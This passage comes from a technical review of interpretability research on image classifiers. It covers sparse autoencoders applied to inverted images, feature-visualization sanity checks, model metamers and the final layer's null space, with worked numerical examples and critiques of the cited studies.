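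The weakness of this design is that the SAE has no directions for anything that occurs only in inverted images. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) finds that, in language models, unfamiliar inputs need more latents and often have a larger reconstruction error. A top-k SAE can't use more than k latents, so it represents an unfamiliar activation with the k latents that score highest, even if none fits well. If Suhail, Tang and Sethi used a top-k SAE, a poor fit could account for some of the differences they found.

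The latents' names also become less reliable on images unlike those used to name them. Karmacharya and colleagues had a vision-language model name a vision transformer's latents from the ImageNet photographs that activated them most, then judge whether the names of an image's most active latents fitted that image. The names fitted 200 ordinary ImageNet images better than 200 images of unfamiliar content or 200 altered versions of familiar content, especially in later layers. An inverted image could likewise activate a latent named "horns" without containing anything that looks like a horn.

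Training the SAE on inverted images instead would let it learn patterns that never occur in photographs. These could help find unexpected ways to trigger a label. But the dictionary would also include whatever the generator's losses, architecture and codes put into the images, and it would lack any feature that the generator never produced. Running photographs through this SAE afterwards is a good way to filter its latents, because a latent that is never active on photographs can't affect their labels.

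Training a single SAE on activations from both natural and inverted images lets us count the latents that only one kind of image uses. But if the inverted images' activations have three times the norm, the same relative error in them counts nine times as much in the squared loss, so they may dominate the dictionary. And if the average activation differs between the two groups, the SAE can learn a latent for that difference, which is active on every inverted image and on no photograph. This latent would mark an image as inverted without corresponding to anything visible in it.

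I would start with the natural-image SAE to test whether inverted images show what the classifier uses on photographs, because that question is about features of photographs.

If its reconstruction error on inverted images turns out to be high, a pooled SAE can show what it missed.

### An analogue from language models

The closest analogue to training an SAE on inverted images comes from language models. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) had each model generate text from only a start marker, then trained top-k SAEs on its activations on that text. They suspected that SAEs trained on outside text learn features of the data that the model doesn't represent, particularly if the text is unlike anything the model has learned well.

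Two new measures were used, the shared-feature ratio and the fake-feature ratio. The shared-feature ratio is the share of latents that have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with their match in an SAE trained with a different random seed. The fake-feature ratio is the share of latents that are active on more than 10% of random tokens. A latent that often responds to meaningless input is unlikely to represent anything specific.

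The results were mixed. For Pythia 2.8B, the shared-feature ratio was 0.29 when the SAEs were trained on the model's own text and between 0.13 and 0.22 when they were trained on three collections of instructions, which Pythia had not been trained to follow. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, the ratio with the model's own text was clearly higher than with only one of the three collections. In all five models that Cho and colleagues compared, SAEs trained on The Pile, a large public collection of mostly web text, had a higher ratio than those trained on the model's own text. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what the models learned, while the models' own text was too narrow.

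Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the model's own text had a lower fake-feature ratio in five of seven models, but the numbers are tiny. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, about 5 of 14,336 latents were fake with its own text, compared with about 6 and 9 with the two web collections. The SAEs trained on the model's own text also did best in 12 of 18 tests of how well a simple classifier worked on the reconstructed activations.

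This modestly supports training SAEs on data that a model generates, but the support may not extend to inverted images. A language model learns to produce text like its training data, but a classifier never learns to produce images, and the inverted images of Suhail, Tang and Sethi resemble nothing in the training data. In that respect they are closer to the random tokens that Cho and colleagues use to identify fake features, so an SAE trained on them might contain many latents that count as fake. One could check this by running noise images through the classifier and counting the SAE latents that are often active.

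### SAE codes for unfamiliar photographs

Two studies from 2026 used only natural images to test the suggestion that SAE latents could reveal anomalies. Oh, Shin and Kim trained their SAE on the vectors from which a vision transformer computes its logits for ImageNet photographs. For each class, they identified a core set, the 5% of latents with the highest average activation. The core sets of different classes barely overlapped, but random sets of the same size would also overlap little, with a Jaccard index of about 0.03.

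Oh and colleagues then tested photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes. When the classifier labelled such a photograph "plant pot", for instance, the photograph activated the core latents for plant pots, but more weakly and more evenly than real plant pots did. It hardly activated the core latents for rosehips, an unrelated class. They used these differences to build a detector for unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, the detector wrongly accepted 41.0% of unfamiliar images, compared with 43.4% for the next best method.

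To detect images with unfamiliar content, Karmacharya and colleagues trained SAEs at several layers and compared each image's codes with the average codes for its predicted class. On a vision transformer, their detector wrongly accepted 26.4% of unfamiliar images, compared with 33.9% for the best alternative. On ResNet-50 it wrongly accepted 30.5%, slightly more than the best alternative's 29.3%. Including earlier layers improved detection on every test collection. But adding the raw activations of earlier layers also helped a detector that uses no SAE, so some of the improvement comes from using more layers rather than from the SAEs.

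SAE codes can therefore help to detect unfamiliar images, as Suhail, Tang and Sethi suggested. However, Oh and colleagues found that unfamiliar photographs mostly activated the predicted class's usual latents at lower strength, whereas Suhail, Tang and Sethi's inverted images reportedly activated a different set. This may be because inverted images are much further from the training data, or because the 2024 comparison counted weak latents as much as strong ones. Overlap figures weighted by strength would help to decide between these explanations.

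### Inverted images as a "garbage" class

Suhail, Tang and Sethi also used inverted images to train classifiers to reject unfamiliar inputs. They added a "garbage" class, which at first contained only random noise. After each pass through the training data, they inverted the classifier, added the inverted images to the garbage class and continued training. They weighted the loss to make up for the unequal class sizes.

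The paper tests MNIST classifiers on FashionMNIST, SVHN classifiers on CIFAR-10, and vice versa. The classifiers put most of the unfamiliar images in the garbage class. The paper also reports that every prediction on a familiar image was more confident than any prediction that mistook an unfamiliar image for a familiar class. A single confidence threshold would therefore catch all of those mistakes.

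Suhail, Shaik and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave the first accuracy figures. Classifiers trained on one of the four datasets rejected between 77% and 90% of the images from each of the others. *TIE* then made the method more selective, adding an inverted image to the garbage class only if the classifier was uncertain about it. For a classifier with m outputs, its measure of uncertainty simplifies to

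U = (1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²) / (1 − 1/m)

The uncertainty is 0 when one output has all the probability and 1 when all outputs are equally likely. With 11 outputs and the probability split evenly between two of them, it is 0.55. The cut-off is the average uncertainty on the training images plus half a standard deviation. A counterfeit that the classifier labels with near certainty would have an uncertainty close to 0, so this rule would leave it out of the garbage class.

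The table compares this method with a garbage class that contained only noise throughout. The rejection rates are averages over the other five datasets.

| Training data | Accuracy on own test set: noise only → inverted images | Unfamiliar images rejected: noise only → inverted images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.5% → 99.1% | 29% → 97% |
| FashionMNIST | 91.3% → 92.6% | 34% → 93% |
| SVHN | 87.9% → 89.4% | 34% → 89% |
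| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% → 85.5% | 37% → 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.5% → 78.1% | 33% → 89% |
| TinyImageNet | 52.2% → 54.8% | 32% → 88% |

The improvement in rejection is large, but noise is a weak baseline. Almost any varied collection of structured images might improve rejection more than noise does. Filling the garbage class with scrambled training images, or with the outputs of an untrained generator, would test whether inversion itself is responsible.

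The later results also contradict the claim of a clear threshold. If the claim were true, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images would reject every unfamiliar image that the classifier had not put in the garbage class. With the uncertainty measure above, the SVHN classifier instead accepted 96% of the MNIST digits it had not put in that class. A measure based on distances between activations cut this to 5%. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, however, the best of four measures still accepted 66% of the CIFAR-100 images not put in the garbage class, or about 11% of all the CIFAR-100 images in the test.

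The most informative result about features is that the classifiers learned to reject many of their own inverted images without losing accuracy on familiar images. If the patterns in the inverted images had been essential for recognising real digits or clothes, learning to reject those images should have made the classifiers less accurate. This suggests that the patterns were dispensable, although a classifier could also have relied on them at first and then learned other features to replace them.

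The inverted images also changed during training, starting as noise and gradually coming to resemble their classes. *TIE* presents this as a view of how the classifier organises what it has learned. But the classifier was trained against its own earlier inversions, so the images don't show what an ordinary classifier has learned. On t-SNE maps of the penultimate layer, the MNIST classes became compact clusters while the garbage class grew to fill the centre. Some of that growth may reflect the number of garbage images. At about 1,000 per class in each of 20 rounds, there would be over 200,000 by the end, compared with 60,000 training digits.

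## Does the network process inverted images as it processes natural ones?

A classifier can give the same label to a photograph of a cow and an image of a cow produced by inversion, even if the two activate quite different units. This seems to happen with at least one popular inversion method. Through about two thirds of the network, an inverted image's activations are no closer to those of photographs of its class than an unrelated photograph's are. This finding comes from one network and ten classes, so it may not hold for other kinds of inverted image.

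### Comparing activations layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proposed the comparison as a sanity check. They argue that if a picture explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do, perhaps including a unit for paws. They tested InceptionV1 with the method of Olah and colleagues, using class logits as targets because each logit has a known class.

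One experiment compared activations for inverted images with those for correctly classified photographs across the network's 138 layers and sub-layers. It used ten inverted images for each of ten randomly chosen classes. It covered only a sample of the possible pairs, because comparing all the validation photographs would have taken an estimated 1,800 years.

Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the values within each activation and compares the two rankings. When no values are tied, it is

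ρ = 1 − 6·Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n·(n² − 1))

where n is the number of values and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of value i. If four units rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for one image and 2, 1, 3, 4 for another, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

A correlation of 0.3 might be high in one layer and low in another, so they rescaled the results for each layer:

score = (s_inv − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

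Here s_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, s_diff is the average between photographs of different classes, and s_inv is the average between inverted images and photographs of their class. If these are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.32, the score is 0.02/0.20 = 0.1. A score of 1 means that an inverted image of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

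The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other measures, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, gave the same result.

The scores were low in both the early and middle layers. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low scores might be expected in the early layers, because an inverted image can have strange colours and fine textures and still show the right object. But they argue that the middle layers should have scored higher, because Olah and colleagues describe these layers as responding to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should at least have a cat's parts.

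Another reason I find the middle layers more convincing than the early ones is that the score is sensitive to noise when s_same − s_diff is small. This difference is presumably small in a layer that detects edges, where two photographs of cats have little more in common than a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane. Geirhos and colleagues left out a layer only if the difference was below 0.01. If it is 0.02, a change of 0.01 in s_inv moves the score by 0.5. They smoothed the curve over seven layers, which reduces the noise, but a score near 0 still means little in layers where images of the same class are hardly more similar than images of different classes.

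The comparison also depends on position, because the correlation pairs each value in a layer with the value at the same position in the other image. InceptionV1's largest layer has 802,816 values (64 channels at 112 × 112 positions). Images made with this method often repeat a pattern throughout, so they could activate the same channels as natural images but at different positions. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the gap comes from differences in position.

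### Is it only because inverted images are unusual?

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an ordinary change in the type of image can't explain the low scores. To test whether the network processes any unusual image differently, they recalculated s_same and s_diff with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard models are 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate on it. NINCO contains only things outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class resembled one another much more than the inverted images resembled ImageNet photographs of their class, except in the last few layers.

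This control is weaker than it looks because it compares unusual photographs with each other, while the original check compares an unusual image with an ordinary one. A closer control would compare sketches of cats with photographs of cats. If correctly labelled sketches also scored near 0 in the middle layers, a low score would be a poor reason to reject a picture as an explanation.

More recent evidence from a different setting is consistent with the check. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) makes sparse edits to a white canvas until an image encoder's output closely matches the one it gives for a chosen target. It then blends the edited canvas with a real photograph of the target. Similarity to the target generally rises as the edits fade in on the white canvas, but it often drops sharply as the photograph fades in over the edited canvas, and recovers only once the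 photograph dominates. If similarity were a linear function of the pixels, a half-and-half blend would score halfway between the two images, so the drop suggests that the two images reach a high score in different ways. However, two superimposed photographs of the same object might produce a similar drop, and the experiment doesn't examine the layers between the pixels and the output.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". That conclusion is too general for a test of one method on one network, and they list the small choice of networks among their limitations. The test does show that we can't assume a network processes an inverted image and a natural one the same way just because it gives them the same label.

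Passing the check wouldn't show which part of an image a unit responds to, either. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would activate the same units as the photographs and pass the check, even though the cow doesn't affect that unit's response.

### What the check implies for an SAE

An SAE near the input, like those Gorton trained on InceptionV1, could still correctly describe the edges and colours in an inverted image of a cow. But the scores suggest that, on average, the latents active on that image would match those active on cow photographs no better than the latents active on a pizza photograph would. Applying an early SAE to inverted images is therefore a poor way to find out what the classifier uses to recognise cows.

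Inverted and natural images should share more SAE latents in the last third of the network, but the inversion itself forces some of this agreement. Any image with a high logit for class c, whether inverted or natural, must have a penultimate activation with a large component along w_c, the final layer's weights for that class. Agreement along w_c therefore only confirms that the inversion worked, and evidence about other features has to come from agreement in other directions.

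The most informative layers are probably those in between, where photographs of a class already have similar activations but the target doesn't yet determine the activation. These include many of the layers with scores near 0. Suhail, Tang and Sethi used an SAE at the penultimate layer, so the different latents they reported are not just another case of the low scores in earlier layers.

High rank correlation doesn't guarantee similar latents. Multiplying every value in an activation by three leaves the ranks unchanged, and Geirhos and colleagues report that inverted images usually activate their target units much more strongly than photographs do. The small SAE from the earlier example encodes (1, 1) as 1.41 on its diagonal latent and reconstructs it exactly. For (3, 3), the latent is 7.07 and the reconstruction is (5, 5), because the encoder subtracts a constant that is right only for the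 smaller activation. Anyone comparing latents should therefore also compare the sizes of the activations.

The check doesn't cover images optimised for an early latent, such as the ones Gorton used to help interpret curve detectors. Those images have a different target, and only a few layers process them before it. One could run the same comparison on those layers, using photographs that activate the latent instead of photographs of a class.

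### What a maximum leaves undetermined

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone who can modify a network can make its visualizations unrelated to its behaviour on natural images. Visualizations of this kind can't rule that out because, according to their theory, we can infer very little about a function's other values from where it is highest and lowest.

Suppose a unit takes a single number x between 0 and 1 and computes either x or x⁵⁰. Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so minimising and maximising the unit's response gives the same two inputs either way. But at x = 0.9, the first function gives 0.9 and the second about 0.005. Someone who has seen only the extremes must make the same prediction for both functions. The best compromise is about 0.45, which is wrong by about 0.45 for either one.

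Suppose we know a function's minimum and maximum, f_min and f_max, and one input that produces each. If we predict the halfway value for every other input, we are never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if we know that the function is a neural network. For any rule, some function with the same minimum and maximum has an input on which the rule is wrong by at least that amount.

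Two very small networks are enough to prove it for a range of 0 to 1:

f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

Both f₁ and f₂ are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5, f₁ is still 0 and f₂ is already 1. Any prediction there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. We can't even say whether the response is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

Stronger assumptions only partly solve this problem. Assuming that the function never decreases doesn't help, because both of these functions meet that condition. Assuming that it is convex reduces the unavoidable error from a half to a quarter of the range. If we know that it changes slowly enough, we can make some predictions. The extremes determine the whole function only when it is very simple, such as a straight line in one variable.

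A linear classifier with just two pixels can already be ambiguous. Take these two classifiers, with each pixel between 0 and 1:

g₁ = 0.9·x₁ − 0.1·x₂ + 0.1

g₂ = 0.1·x₁ − 0.9·x₂ + 0.9

For both g₁ and g₂, the highest-scoring image is (1, 0), a bright first pixel and a dark second one, with a score of 1. The lowest-scoring is (0, 1), with a score of 0. But g₁ depends mainly on the first pixel and g₂ mainly on the second, so the image (1, 1) scores 0.9 with g₁ and 0.1 with g₂.

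Here an image prior can recover the weights, which the maximum alone does not reveal. If we allow any pixel values and maximise the score minus λ‖x‖², the best image is w/(2λ), where w is the vector of weights. With λ = 0.5, this gives (0.9, −0.1) for g₁ and (0.1, −0.9) for g₂. Geirhos and colleagues mention that regularisation could make prediction reliable for linear functions. There is no such guarantee for deep networks, because the weights that matter change from one image to another.

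### From extremes to samples

The conditioned generator of Suhail and colleagues samples many images for each class instead of looking for a single maximum, so the proof about extremes doesn't apply to it directly.

Samples can distinguish units whose maxima are identical. Suppose a generator returns inputs spread evenly over every x that gives a response of at least 0.9. These inputs range from 0.9 to 1 for the unit that computes x, but only from about 0.998 to 1 for the unit that computes x⁵⁰.

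This works only if the generator covers the whole range. A generator that has collapsed to a single point near x = 1 returns the same result for both units, and checking the classifier's labels would not reveal this. With real images, nobody knows the full set of images a classifier accepts. If the inverted sevens vary little, the classifier might accept only a narrow range of sevens, or the generator might have covered only a small part of a wider range.

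Even full coverage of one region leaves the rest of image space open. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share five or ten local maxima and still behave very differently close to them. The same reasoning applies to any finite list of images and scores, unless we know how fast the score can change. If it can change by at most L per unit of distance, then

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

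Suppose L is 2 and an inverted image x′ has a score of 0.95. A photograph at a distance of 0.1 from x′ must then score at least 0.75, but one at a distance of 1 could have any score between 0 and 1. Inverted images that look like nothing in the training data are presumably far from every photograph, so we may learn little about photographs even from thousands of them. The theorem's main lesson also applies to a sampling generator, though the proof doesn't.

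The obvious response is to sample closer to natural images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a feature by how it changes the distribution of natural images:

q(x) = p(x)·exp(β·s(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is how common an image is, s(x) is the feature's activation, β sets how strongly the distribution favors high activations, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the distribution of natural images of any with the same average activation.

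Suppose there are three kinds of image, making up 90%, 9% and 1% of the total, with activations of 0, 1 and 2. Reweighting with β = 1 changes the shares to about 74%, 20% and 6%. Activation maximization would show only the third kind. Selecting images with an activation above 0.5 would show the last two kinds, but 90% of those images would have an activation of 1 rather than 2. The reweighted distribution favours stronger activations but still includes typical images.

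Zhou and colleagues apply this to SAE-like features of DINOv3, using a diffusion model in place of p(x). This seems a better answer to the theorem than collecting more maxima, because the samples come from the region where we want to make predictions. However, the diffusion model can add content of its own, as can any learned prior used for inversion.

### What people can predict from the pictures

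The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that misleading functions exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them, which Geirhos and colleagues treat as an open problem. They defend the theorem by arguing that their counterexamples are very simple functions that a network could easily learn. Experiments with people give some idea of how informative the pictures are for units in a real network.

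Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants reference images for a channel of InceptionV1 and asked them to choose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. The references were either synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues or photographs that strongly activated the channel. Ten people took part in the main experiment and 23 in a second one.

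Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. With only one reference image, the figures were 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people, and carefully selected channels were not significantly easier than random ones.

The task was deliberately easy, since one photograph came from those that activated the channel most and the other from those that activated it least. It may also favour natural references, because if they all show dogs on grass, a participant can pick the new photograph of a dog on grass without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog, its ears or the grass.

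Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, removed this shortcut. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants chose which copy activated the unit more. Both copies showed the same scene, so participants could not rely on overall resemblance to the references. The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed data from 50 in each condition.

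| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered patches |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | about 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

Without references, participants in the second task probably scored above 50% because covering the main object often matters most. Synthetic images and photographs each raised scores by about seven points. Mixing the two types didn't help further, and neither did blurring everything in the photographs except the most important patch. So synthetic images do contain some information about causes, but not noticeably more than photographs, even though researchers often prefer them for that purpose.

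Geirhos and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that people find natural images more interpretable, but only Borowski and colleagues found this. In the task with covered patches, the two types of image helped participants about equally. Geirhos and colleagues also suggest that photographs could have an advantage because the network processes the two types of image differently. This is possible, but the participants saw images made for channels throughout the network, whereas the sanity check used images made for class logits. Testing the explanation would require running the check on the channels from these experiments.

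The theorem applies to photographs too, because two units can share their ten most activating photographs and differ on all the others. Yet participants who saw such photographs were right 92% of the time, so the units in a trained network are evidently not the worst case, at least when the question is easy. Both results can hold, because a person can predict one function well and fail on another with the same extremes. But, as Geirhos and colleagues say, nobody knows in advance which kind of unit they are looking at.

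The theory implies that simpler functions should be easier to understand. To look for evidence of this, they took 84 units from a later human study and measured how sharply the gradient turned while they optimised an image for each unit. Units with smaller turns in the first few steps were easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36. But the correlation weakened when they included all 512 steps, and a second measure, the distance of the optimisation path from a straight line, showed no relationship, so they are right to call the result preliminary.

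### Newer methods and the missing test

Geirhos and colleagues still think visualizations are useful for exploration. They advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis, recommend looking at natural examples as well, and ask researchers to run the sanity check on every new method. Nobody seems to have published results of the check for a visualization method from 2025 or 2026.

The closest test is a plausibility score in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). The score measures how far a visualization is from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers, so it tests much the same thing as the sanity check. The work applies it to two vision transformers and a convolutional classifier. The methods compared include the work's own, MACO, which takes the strength of each spatial frequency from typical images and optimises only how the frequencies line up. *Sparks of Explainability*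 acknowledges that no single score of this kind is enough.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, optimise an image to resemble photographs of a class in the network's intermediate layers. They adjust the image until the values in each channel have the same distribution as those the photographs produce, sorting the two sets of values before comparing them. If a channel has the values (0, 0, 5, 1) at four positions in a photograph and (4, 0, 1, 0) in the new image, sorting pairs the 5 with the 4 and the 1 with the 1, so the mean squared error is only 0.25 although the peaks are in different places. Matching distributions is stricter than matching stored means and variances, as Yin and colleagues did, because two very different distributions can have the same mean and variance.

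The table shows how often ResNet-50 classified its own inverted images as the intended class, and how often CLIP, which was not used to make them, did the same.

| Method | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Photographs | – | 69.1% |

The first row matters for the sanity check, which used the same basic method. If InceptionV1 also gives many of these images the wrong label, some of the low scores may come from failed inversions. A fairer check would use only images that the classifier labels as intended, and would include methods that almost always succeed, such as DeepInversion and the conditioned generator of Suhail and colleagues.

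Participants in a 58-person study also found VITAL's images easier to understand than those of the other methods. But the reference photographs act as a strong prior, so grass behind the reference cows can appear in the image whether or not the class logit depends on it. Görgün and colleagues recognise this problem, especially for units inside the network, and reduce it by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. If these estimates are accurate, grass should disappear from a picture of a unit for birds' beaks.

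A method that optimises for similar activations should also do better on a check that measures similar activations, which makes a good score less impressive. VITAL could allow a stronger test. Görgün and colleagues found that, for ResNet-50, matching the outputs of only the first and last blocks was enough to produce high-quality images. If those images also produced activations like those of photographs of their class in the middle blocks, which the optimisation did not directly require, that would be evidence that the network processes the two in similar ways.

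## Why do inverted images often look unlike their class, and does robust training change that?

Without a strong prior, an inverted image often looks like static, even when the classifier labels it with near certainty. Priors can hide this, so the clearest evidence comes from showing people images inverted without a prior in a controlled test. People mostly can't tell what images from the late layers of ordinary networks are meant to show. Networks trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs give more recognisable images, but the improvement is incomplete, and these images are evidence about those networks only.

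### Model metamers

A model metamer is a synthetic input whose activation at a chosen layer matches that of a natural input. The term comes from research on colour vision, where two physically different lights can look identical because the eye responds to them in the same way.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers of photographs and asked people what they showed. They started each metamer from white noise and adjusted its pixels to minimise

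‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the photograph's activation and A′ the metamer's. The search took 24,000 steps, and the largest allowed step halved every 3,000. They left out image priors on purpose, because a prior makes the image easier to recognise without changing the network. They also chose layers that all of the network's paths run through, so a match at one layer carried over to every later layer, including the logits. The activations in earlier layers could still differ.

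A failed search could also produce an unrecognisable image, so each metamer had to pass two checks. On three measures of similarity, its activation had to match the photograph's far better than the activations of a million random pairs of training images matched each other. The network also had to give the metamer and the photograph the same label. The matches were generally close, with correlations near 1, and the small differences in their quality did not predict which metamers people recognised.

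Feather and colleagues tested ten visual networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger collections. They used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bears, bottles and trucks. Each participant saw each photograph only once, either unaltered or as a metamer, for 0.3 seconds, then saw a noise pattern and clicked on one of 16 icons. About 20 people took part for each group of five networks.

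People recognised metamers from the early layers, which look much like the original photographs. Their accuracy fell in later layers and was close to chance, about 6%, at the last stages. In a laboratory pilot of the same task, people recognised 89% of ordinary photographs. The wrong answers for late-stage metamers followed no reliable pattern, so the images didn't resemble some other category either.

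Neither training on class labels nor reliance on texture explains why metamers are hard to recognise. Four networks trained without labels gave similar results, and networks trained on stylised pictures, which make texture a less reliable cue than shape, had metamers that were just as hard to recognise. Adding the priors of Mahendran and Vedaldi made AlexNet's metamers easier for people to recognise, but they were still much harder to recognise than photographs, and the priors tended to worsen the match between the metamers' activations and those of the original images.

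A metamer that looks like static can still contain what the network responds to. In the toy search that started from (0, 0, 9), the brightest pixel in the result was left over from the starting noise. The metamer experiment therefore shows how much of an image a late layer doesn't respond to, but is weaker evidence of what the layer does respond to.

### Images that match several networks

Feather and colleagues also ran each network's metamers through the other networks, which generally misclassified the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of various networks, the metamers that other networks classified correctly were largely the ones that people recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has its own invariances, meaning image changes that don't alter its response but do alter the responses of other networks and people.

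If so, an image that matches several networks at once should look more normal. Suppose we add a second classifier, with a logit of 2·x₁ − x₃, to the toy classifier with a logit of 2·x₁ − x₂. The third pixel doesn't affect the first classifier's logit, but it does affect the second's. The images that match (1, 0, 0) on both classifiers therefore form a line instead of a plane.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this with real networks. Their search runs for 40,000 steps on one image, switching to the next network every ten steps. One set of networks was a ConvNeXt, an AlexNet and two ResNets. They tested the metamers on about 25 networks not used in the search. For the sets that worked well, the test networks classified about 42% of late-stage metamers correctly, with wide variation between networks.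 In most of the earlier experiments, the figure was below 20%.

Sets of ordinary vision transformers did not produce recognisable late-stage metamers. Robust transformers produced natural-looking ones, but other networks often misclassified them, so an image can look natural without containing what other networks need to classify it. Lukas and colleagues describe the convolutional metamers as more human-like, but they ran no tests with people. Other networks are a reasonable substitute for people because Feather and colleagues found a correlation between the two, but they found it using metamers of single networks rather than sets.

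An image that satisfies four networks may be less useful than it looks for explaining one classifier. It tends to show what the four have in common, and features specific to that classifier, such as a watermark it uses to recognise cows, are likely to disappear.

### What a class score leaves free

A metamer has to match a whole layer, whereas an image optimised for a class score has to satisfy only one number. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, explored how much an image can change while that number stays about the same. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts from a reference image r and looks for images x that do well on two goals at once:

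maximise ‖a(x) − a(r)‖ and minimise |u(x) − u(r)|

Here u is the class logit and a is the activation at some earlier layer, or the pixels themselves. A generator trained on natural images turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and an evolutionary algorithm, which uses no gradients, keeps adjusting the lists that give the best combinations of the two goals.

Moving far from the reference in pixel space mostly altered brightness and contrast. Moving far in a middle layer altered texture and colour, and doing so in a late layer tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects. Tausani and colleagues then asked 25 people to sort the images into 12 categories. For a standard ResNet-50, people recognised images from the late layer more often than those from the middle layer or pixel space.

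This seems to contradict the metamer result, but a late-layer metamer matches the photograph's activation at that layer, while Stretch-and-Squeeze makes the activation as different as possible. One plausible reason the images are better is that a large change in the pixels needs no coherent content, whereas a large change in late-layer activations that keeps the class score may need something like a new pose.

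The generator also partly explains why the images are recognisable. Tausani and colleagues note that their images lack the fine patterns usually found in images optimised for standard networks, which they attribute to the generator's bias towards natural images. All the images came from the same generator, so the comparison between layers is still informative, but the recognisable images don't show that an unrestricted search would find similar ones. The class score also wasn't fully constant, falling by an average of 34% from its value for the reference image in a first test on a robust network.

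#### Putting the null space into words

The last linear layer leaves some content free in a way that we can calculate exactly. Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, describe that content in words. They take an image's penultimate activation f and remove the part that lies in the final layer's null space:

f̃ = f − Π·f

The matrix Π projects onto the null space, so f and f̃ have identical logits. To find out what the removal changed, Yadid and colleagues train a linear map T that predicts CLIP's vector for an image from the classifier's activation. CLIP puts pictures and phrases in the same space, so they can compare both T(f) and T(f̃) with a phrase such as "an image of a jellyfish". They compute two scores in degrees:

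- The image score is the angle between T(f) and T(f̃), which measures how much the content changed overall.
- The attribute score is the angle between T(f) and the phrase, minus the angle between T(f̃) and the phrase.

Suppose the penultimate layer has two units and the final layer has a single row, (1, 1). The activation (3, 1) has a logit of 4. Its null-space part is (1, −1), and removing it leaves (2, 2), whose logit is also 4. If T is the identity and the phrase lies along (1, 0), the angle to the phrase grows from 18.4 to 45 degrees. The image score is 26.6 degrees and the attribute score is −26.6 degrees. The attribute score is negative because the null-space part had brought the activation closer to the phrase, although it contributed nothing to the logit.

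Yadid and colleagues applied this to 10,000 activations from each of five ImageNet classifiers, using the name of each image's class as the phrase. They argue that a good classifier should have high image scores and attribute scores near zero, because it can discard backgrounds and colours but should not discard evidence of the class. DinoViT, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, came closest, with attribute scores typically within one degree of zero. ResNet-50 had larger and more uneven scores, with porcupines and sports cars among the worst classes. On the project's demonstration page, *SING* (2026), an attribute score of more than 4 degrees in either direction is considered substantial.

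They also added content instead of removing it. They moved activations for sports cars towards "an image of a jellyfish" within the null space, which leaves the logits unchanged, until the image score reached 40 degrees. The attribute score then had an average size of 12.0 degrees for ResNet-50 and 5.0 for DinoViT.

This helps explain why an image inverted from its logits can look like something else, because much of what CLIP would use to name the object doesn't affect the logits. However, the altered activations may not be ones that any image could produce. ResNet-50's penultimate activations are averages of ReLU outputs, so they can't be negative, but adding or removing a null-space vector can make some of them negative. The pictures accompanying the results come from a separate image generator, and Yadid and colleagues use them only as illustrations.

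The final layer's null space also can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary networks still give unrecognisable images when the inversion matches the complete penultimate activation, including its null-space component.

### Faint features or accidental responses

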